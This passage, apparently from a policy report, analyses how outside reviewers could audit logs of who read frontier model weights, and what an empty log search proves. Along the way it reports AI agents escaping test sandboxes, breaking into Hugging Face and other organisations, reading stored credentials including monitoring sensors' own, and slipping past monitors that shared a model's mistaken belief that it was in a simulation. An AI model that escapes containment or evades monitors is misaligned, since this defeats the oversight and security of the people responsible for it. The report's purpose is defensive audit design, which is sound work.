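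Sharing the log also means relying on the reviewer's security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access to AI models. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google. Its list covers access to models, but accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that lasts too long are equally risks for logs. Its recommended principles include collecting as little data as possible and setting time limits on access. Fernhill could leave out fields the reviewer doesn't need, such as software versions, and have the reviewer's login expire when the review ends.

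METR already limits which of its own staff can see confidential information. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. These rules limit what one careless or dishonest employee can leak, but they protect less against an intruder in the systems where those researchers work.

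Older logs are also less risky to release if the developer has since changed its systems. If Fernhill has moved its checkpoints and replaced the accounts that read them, last year's log is less useful to a thief. Fernhill could therefore release raw entries about an old incident but offer only supervised searches of recent entries.

### What reviewers have received so far

METR has had the most access of any outside reviewer that has published its arrangements in detail. For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave it the unredacted risk report, an internal team's unredacted critique, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. When it published the review, METR said it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not hold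 up against a developer trying to game them. METR (2026) again had an unredacted report when it reviewed Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6, and found several of the supporting claims weak.

In METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information. METR also said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

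Under the same terms, a company could withdraw from a review of its weight logs after the reviewer found an unexplained read, so the published results would be mostly clean and therefore misleading. Announcing each review when it starts would largely solve this, because readers would notice if no result followed.

The access grew later in the year. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected.

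On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news article by Akinai (2026) adds that they can use internal tools almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

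In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of these published arrangements appears to include logs of who read the weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three subjects for such work: whether models have harmful aims, whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how far AI is speeding up research. The second comes closest to requiring these logs. METR's 2025 review covered nine routes to sabotage, including a model copying itself out of the company. A reviewer studying that route might need the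 log of reads by agents but would have no reason to examine reads by engineers.

Employee-like access also doesn't guarantee that the six METR staff can open the weight log, because most employees should not be able to. The METR staff are well placed to ask for it, and a supervised search would be easy to arrange because they are in the building. They would still need the right skills. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

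### How Anthropic redacted METR's findings

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the redaction terms for the eleven-week project. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

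METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Redactions can hide differences in emphasis as well as facts. Brinsa compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but said the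 models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A finding about weight logs would lose less to redaction than a finding about research speed. A reviewer could publish the number of entries searched, the number of unexplained reads and the share of planted test reads that the log recorded, none of which would help a competitor. Gaps in coverage are harder to report. Readers most need to know which routes to the weights leave no record, but publishing that would help a thief. A reviewer could publish how many routes have gaps and whether the conclusion depends on those gaps, and give the details only to the developer's board and, where the law allows, a regulator.

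### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them. At the highest, they can rule out company deception serious enough to affect the result. The levels apply to whole audits, so placing log access on the scale takes some judgment.

| Level | What it involves | Log access that would probably fit |
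|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for leading AI models | Written statement, summary table or screen-share, with follow-up questions |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a view of the whole company; a near-term goal for the leading developers | Queries the reviewer wrote, or read-only search, across every system that holds weights |
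| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; not yet feasible | Full copy, checked against deposited hashes and unannounced test reads |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | Records of every route from equipment the developer cannot control |

A full copy of the log does not reach level 4 by itself, because a dishonest developer could have prevented entries from being written. Most of the methods the table lists for level 3 already exist, so a developer could adopt them for its weight logs before anyone can audit a whole AI company at that level.

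Brundage and colleagues recommended that leading developers aim for level 2, and they included theft of AI models among the risks that audits should cover. They proposed giving the full audit report to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first such state law. The law does not appear to specify what access logs must contain, so the audits will probably vary in how closely they examine them. An auditor who only has to confirm that a developer monitors access to its weights could do that from a policy document and a screen-share, at level 1.

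Annual audits also require the company to keep the whole year's logs until the audit ends. With 90-day retention, an auditor arriving at the end of 2028 could search only the logs from October through December.

### Who chooses the question

The volume of entries is the best argument for a summary. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 1,100 working hours. A reviewer reading Fernhill's log for that long, at one entry a second, would cover about four million entries. When 500 machines load the checkpoint in small pieces, they generate that many in about 46 minutes.

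Fernhill's staff also understand the entries better than a visitor does. They know that a certain job fails and restarts every Tuesday, which would look to a visitor like somebody reading the weights twice. A summary keeps staff names and network addresses inside the company. For a routine yearly check, a reviewer with a good summary and a few hours of staff time may learn more than one with the raw logs and nobody to explain them.

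However, whoever writes the summary chooses which question it answers. Fernhill's analyst, who left out programs and two storage accounts, may not have been dishonest. People who run a system tend to ask about the parts they already watch, so their summaries can miss the unwatched parts, where a thief has the best chance.

Reviewers summarise too, and the public cannot check their summaries either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She adds that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Such claims are easier to make about access to weights. For example, "No account outside this list read these files between January and June" is precise, and a second reviewer with the same log could test it. If reviewers publish the wording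 of a claim and how they tested it, readers get something better than an expert's opinion, even if the log entries stay secret.

The volume argument is weaker than it first appears, because a program can match the reads to jobs and leave a short list of unmatched reads. The reviewer then mainly lacks knowledge of Fernhill's systems, which interviews can supply. Fernhill can reasonably explain its log to the reviewer, but the reviewer should choose what to search for.

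### Between a summary and a full copy

The simplest compromise is for the reviewer to write the queries and Fernhill to run them. The reviewer can include some with known answers, such as a count that should match the cloud provider's bill, and send all the queries at once so that staff cannot tell which ones matter. If Fernhill refuses a query, the reviewer should report the refusal, just as METR may report that Anthropic removed something. This arrangement protects the raw entries well, but each follow-up question may take days.

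An on-site room is faster. The reviewer searches the log on a Fernhill computer with no outside connection and takes away only notes that Fernhill has checked for secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for the most sensitive material, with part of the audit team working on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The two sides must agree beforehand that Fernhill can strike out a machine name but not a number or a conclusion. The arrangement still depends on the computer showing the complete log, so the reviewer should run the same tests for missing data as anywhere else.

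By depositing hashes of its log, Fernhill can keep the log in-house and, if an incident is discovered a year later, give reviewers only the relevant entries with their inclusion proofs.

A neutral analyst could also hold the full copy of the logs, run the reviewer's queries on it and pass on the answers. The reviewer would never see the details of Fernhill's defences, and Fernhill could not choose which questions to answer. But the analyst would become another target for thieves, and someone would have to pay for the work. If Fernhill paid, the analyst would have a reason to please Fernhill. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Both rules would suit the analyst too.

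### AI tools for reading large logs

AI models can read far more log entries than people can, but the choice of model affects who controls the search. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that when Hugging Face's security team gave the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs contained the attacker's malicious commands and code, and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download.

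OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes its own technology for sharing data under agreed controls, uses the case to argue that providers need a way to verify who is asking. A downloadable model also helps a reviewer of weight logs keep them secret. It can run on a computer in the on-site room, so no log entry reaches another AI company, which may be the developer's competitor. The reviewer can keep the exact version and rerun the analysis later. Fernhill might offer its own, more capable model, but it would then control the tool used to review its logs.

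Six months of whole-file entries come to about 18 billion tokens, which a model could read for about $90,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens. It would be much cheaper to give the model only the reads that don't match a job, along with text that ordinary programs handle badly, such as the reasons people gave for access.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The output is still a summary, so the reviewer, not the developer, should write the instructions and choose the model. The reviewer also needs to know how often the model misses something. One way to measure this is to add 60 invented suspicious reads to a copy of the log and count how many the model reports. If it reports 45, it has missed a quarter of them, and the reviewer should give less weight to a report from that model that it found nothing suspicious.

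## What an empty log proves

When a search of the logs finds nothing, the company's wording determines how far a reviewer can rely on the result. Companies use three sentences almost interchangeably to report this result, although the sentences mean quite different things.

| Statement | What it is about | How it could be true after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of access" | A search | Staff searched the wrong records, or barely searched |
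| "Our records show no access" | Everything in the logs | The theft left no entry, or the entry has expired |
| "No access occurred" | The weights themselves | It could not be true |

Suppose a Fernhill engineer copies a checkpoint out of crash dumps. Staff could search every log they have and honestly say both "we found no evidence" and "our records show no access," even though the engineer has the weights. If the engineer had instead logged in as "eval-runner" and read the checkpoint bucket, the log would hold at least 400 entries about it, but a query limited to reads by people would miss them. Staff who ran only that query could still truthfully say "we found no evidence," but "our records show no access" would be false.

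A company that claims "our records show no access" has to show that it searched those records correctly. To claim that "no access occurred", it also needs evidence that its logs would have recorded a theft, which is much harder to provide.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" of the engineer "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" model weights, source code or customer data.

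This "no evidence" statement is narrow. OpenAI made it within two weeks of finding the device, while the FBI was still investigating. It covers one person, so it doesn't cover a colleague's account or a borrowed one. The word "inappropriately" also excludes any reads that someone decided the engineer's job allowed.

OpenAI said it had used its models to trace the device to the engineer. The criminal complaint also cites camera footage and questions the engineer asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the complaint mentions a log of weight reads, which systems OpenAI searched, what period the search covered, or whether the engineer could normally open weights. OpenAI may have checked all of this, and an open criminal case is a good reason not to publish the details.

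Later that month the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to some sales, HR and IT systems but said the agents never reached model weights. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports Anthropic as saying that the weights were not compromised, a slightly looser claim. In both versions Anthropic made a definite claim about the weights, but about other intruders it said only that it had no evidence of anyone except Cathedral exploiting the flaws.

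The only records Anthropic described were alerts. Its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. "Some" implies that other activity raised no alert, though the logs may still include it. Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all its testing, so it could not rely on Cathedral's account of what the agents did. Its best argument is probably that sales and HR software does not store weights. But the agents reached internal messages, which sometimes contain passwords. Neither report explains what separates the business systems from the weights, or how far back Anthropic looked for earlier intruders.

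The case of the contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview is easier to assess. The Next Web and ai.rud.is both cite Anthropic's August risk report as saying that nobody took weights. They describe an outside tip, containment within 90 minutes and access that ran through the vendors' environment. Neither mentions a search of storage logs, but one is hardly necessary to support the claim if such a key cannot open the stored files. A reviewer could check this by trying the same kind of key on the checkpoint storage.

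The case is less reassuring about Anthropic's ability to notice misuse. In April, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a private online group had used the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. This may be the same incident, though SiliconANGLE does not connect it with the contractors. If so, the use continued for about two weeks until someone outside the company spoke up.

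Anthropic worded another finding more usefully on 31 August. It had used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations for models that escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests them. In evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, it found no examples of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It added that models had used various misconfigurations, without compromising anything beyond the sandbox. Readers learn which records Anthropic searched, what it searched for and what else it found, but not how often the monitors miss an escape.

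### When silence is evidence

Historians call reasoning from a missing record an argument from silence. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in two letters without mentioning that it destroyed Pompeii. His silence is poor evidence that the town survived, because he was writing mainly about his uncle's death and his own escape.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. His method compares how probable the silence would be if the event had happened with how probable it would be if it had not. Failing to find a fossil midway between two species is some evidence that they share no ancestor, but it is weak because few animals leave fossils. In 2014, Timothy McGrew analysed historians' arguments from silence in similar terms and identified the critical step as the assumption that the source would have mentioned the event.

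OpenAI's conference room is a modern example. It had no camera when somebody planted the device, so the lack of footage was no evidence that nobody had planted it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which, according to the FBI, recorded the engineer checking behind the television. If the new camera had recorded nobody near the device, that would have been evidence that nobody had gone near it since the camera was installed.

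### The probability of theft after an empty search

How much an empty search proves depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that somebody stole the weights in the period under review. Let *d* be the probability that a theft would leave a record that the search finds. Assume for now that the search never produces a false alarm.

Imagine 10,000 developers like Fernhill and a *p* of 2 percent, so that thieves steal from 200 of them. If *d* is 0.9, the searches reveal 180 of the thefts and miss 20. The other 9,820 developers all see an empty result, and 20 of them have lost their weights, which is about 0.2 percent. If *d* is 0.3, the searches miss 140 thefts among 9,940 empty results, or about 1.4 percent. In general,

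probability of theft after an empty search = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator covers the thefts that the search missed, and the denominator covers all empty searches. Equivalently, an empty search multiplies the odds of theft by 1 − *d*. The odds fall by 90% if *d* is 0.9 and by 30% if *d* is 0.3.

Real searches produce false alarms, and staff explain most of them away before reporting that nothing happened. *d* must include the chance that staff would recognise a theft among the odd entries they review. It also depends on the five conditions for a search to find the theft: the system recorded the access, the record arrived, nobody altered it, the log still held it and the query would have found it. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, all five hold only 59 percent of the time. Including a 90 percent chance that staff recognise the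 entry lowers *d* to 53 percent.

*d* also varies with the route to the weights. The following invented figures group the routes in Fernhill's coverage table.

| Route | Share of thefts | Chance that a search finds the theft | Contribution to *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads from storage | 50% | 95% | 0.475 |
| Access on the machines that run the model | 30% | 40% | 0.12 |
| Crash dumps and other copies | 15% | 10% | 0.015 |
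| Other routes | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| All routes | 100% | | 0.61 |

With *d* at 0.61 and *p* at 2 percent, the probability of theft after an empty search is about 0.8 percent. Of the 200 thefts in the earlier example, 78 would go undetected, and only 5 of those would be reads from storage. Perfecting the storage log would reduce the number of missed thefts by 5, while raising the detection rate for running machines from 40 to 80 percent would reduce it by 24.

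### A thief who knows which routes have no log

The average of 0.61 assumes that thieves ignore the logs when choosing a route. An infrastructure engineer at Fernhill may know that the audit trail is off on the research cluster, and an outside intruder can often find out by reading the logging settings. A thief who knows where logging is weak picks the route with the weakest record, so the relevant *d* is the lowest among the routes that thief can use.

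| What an informed thief can use | Route chosen | *d* | Probability of theft after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route | Other routes | 0 | 2% |
| Storage, running machines, dumps and copies | Dumps and copies | 0.10 | 1.8% |
| Storage and running machines | Running machines | 0.40 | 1.2% |
| Storage only | Storage | 0.95 | 0.1% |

In the worst case, the reviewer's estimate is still 2 percent after the search. But not every thief who knows the logs can avoid them, because the unrecorded routes can be slow or hard to use. Hiding two terabytes in replies to customers would take many months, and taking a retired disk requires getting hold of one. If half of the thieves know the logs and choose an unrecorded route, and the rest behave as the average assumes, *d* is about 0.3 and the probability is 1.4 percent.

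An empty log can therefore be strong evidence that one kind of thief did not take the weights, but no evidence about another kind. Fernhill could fairly report from an empty log that nobody outside the company used a stolen storage credential. The same log would be very little evidence about its cluster administrators, who might also be able to turn off logging of their own reads.

To catch an informed thief, Fernhill has to improve detection on the route it monitors worst, and perfecting the storage log would not help. A second, independent record helps most when it covers routes that the log misses. Suppose an egress meter would reveal 80 percent of thefts that leave no log entry. If both the log and the meter are empty, the worst-case probability of theft falls from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. This reduction does not apply if the thief keeps the copy inside the cloud.

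### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

Few companies publish enough about missed incidents to show what *d* is in practice. One exception is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes simulated hacking exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. The models taking part broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic or its evaluation partner, Irregular, noticed until late July.

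Anthropic began a directed search of the transcripts from 141,006 runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and identified all three cases by the next day. Routine monitoring had missed them for months, although the transcripts already existed. A company that reports "no indications" may be relying on either routine monitoring or a directed search, and *d* can be very different for the two.

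The directed search was incomplete too. On 2 September, Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that there had been only three incidents and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth a week later. It dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The July search had missed it by covering only runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet. The same mistake at Fernhill left two storage accounts out of the search for unexplained reads.

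Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which leaves open the possibility of milder cases. Finding all four known incidents doesn't show that the search catches nearly all such incidents. Even if the four were a random sample, a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would find all four one time in twenty. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

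The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. An automated defence at PyPI, the public index of Python software, removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but 15 systems had already run it.

Sampling explains some of the failure. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and the rate for this kind of traffic was 0.2 percent, according to ai.rud.is. If the monitor picked whole runs, it had only a 1.4 percent chance of picking any of the seven runs behind the four incidents. If it picked single requests, it had an 86 percent chance of checking at least one in a run of 1,000, but it might have judged that step without seeing the rest of the attack.

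Records also fail when the reader draws the wrong conclusion from them. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the worst incident. The model had concluded that it was in a simulation, and the monitors made the same mistake after reading its reasoning. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour in the worst one.

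OpenAI staff made a similar misjudgement before the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a security tool alerted staff on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Another team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. In July the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Sabin does not report that the agents altered any records, but before relying on an empty search of that tool, a reviewer should want proof that nobody used those credentials.

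None of this gives a value of *d* for model weights. Developers probably guard checkpoint storage much more closely than Anthropic guarded these evaluations, which would make *d* higher. But Claude never tried to conceal what it did, and its runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A thief would usually be quieter, which would make *d* lower. The incidents are good evidence against assuming a *d* of 0.9 for an untested system.

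### The objection that the numbers are invented

The value of *p* is unknown and the shares of thefts by route are guesses, because too few thefts of weights have become public to estimate either. Nobody should therefore publish 0.8 percent as the probability that Fernhill has lost its weights.

The formula is still useful because a reviewer can judge how much the search contributed without knowing *p*. The odds shrink by the same factor whatever the value of *p*.

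| *p* before the search | After an empty search, *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.61 | *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 14.9% |

Someone who already thinks theft very unlikely will still think so after a search of the log finds nothing, whether the log is good or bad. A company should not present confidence it already had as a finding from its records.

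Some of the inputs to *d* can also be measured. If all 59 reads planted in the checkpoint bucket appear in the log, the 95 percent figure for recording storage reads will be based on a test. A further test could show whether analysts pick out suspicious reads. The share of thefts by each route will remain a matter of judgement, but the calculation shows how much those shares matter. A critic who thinks only 20 percent of thefts would be from storage, 30 percent from running machines, 40 percent from dumps and copies and 10 percent by other routes gets a *d* of 0.35 and a probability of 1.3 percent. The critic and Fernhill can then focus on their disagreement about how thieves behave.

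A company that says "no access occurred" because its search found nothing is assuming that *d* is close to 1 or that *p* was negligible to begin with, even if it gives no numbers. A reviewer can ask which it assumed and what supports that assumption. If the company cannot defend a single value of *d*, the reviewer can report a range and say which kind of thief each end applies to. For Fernhill, the range would run from 0 for an insider who knows which routes have no log to 0.95 for an outsider with a stolen storage credential.
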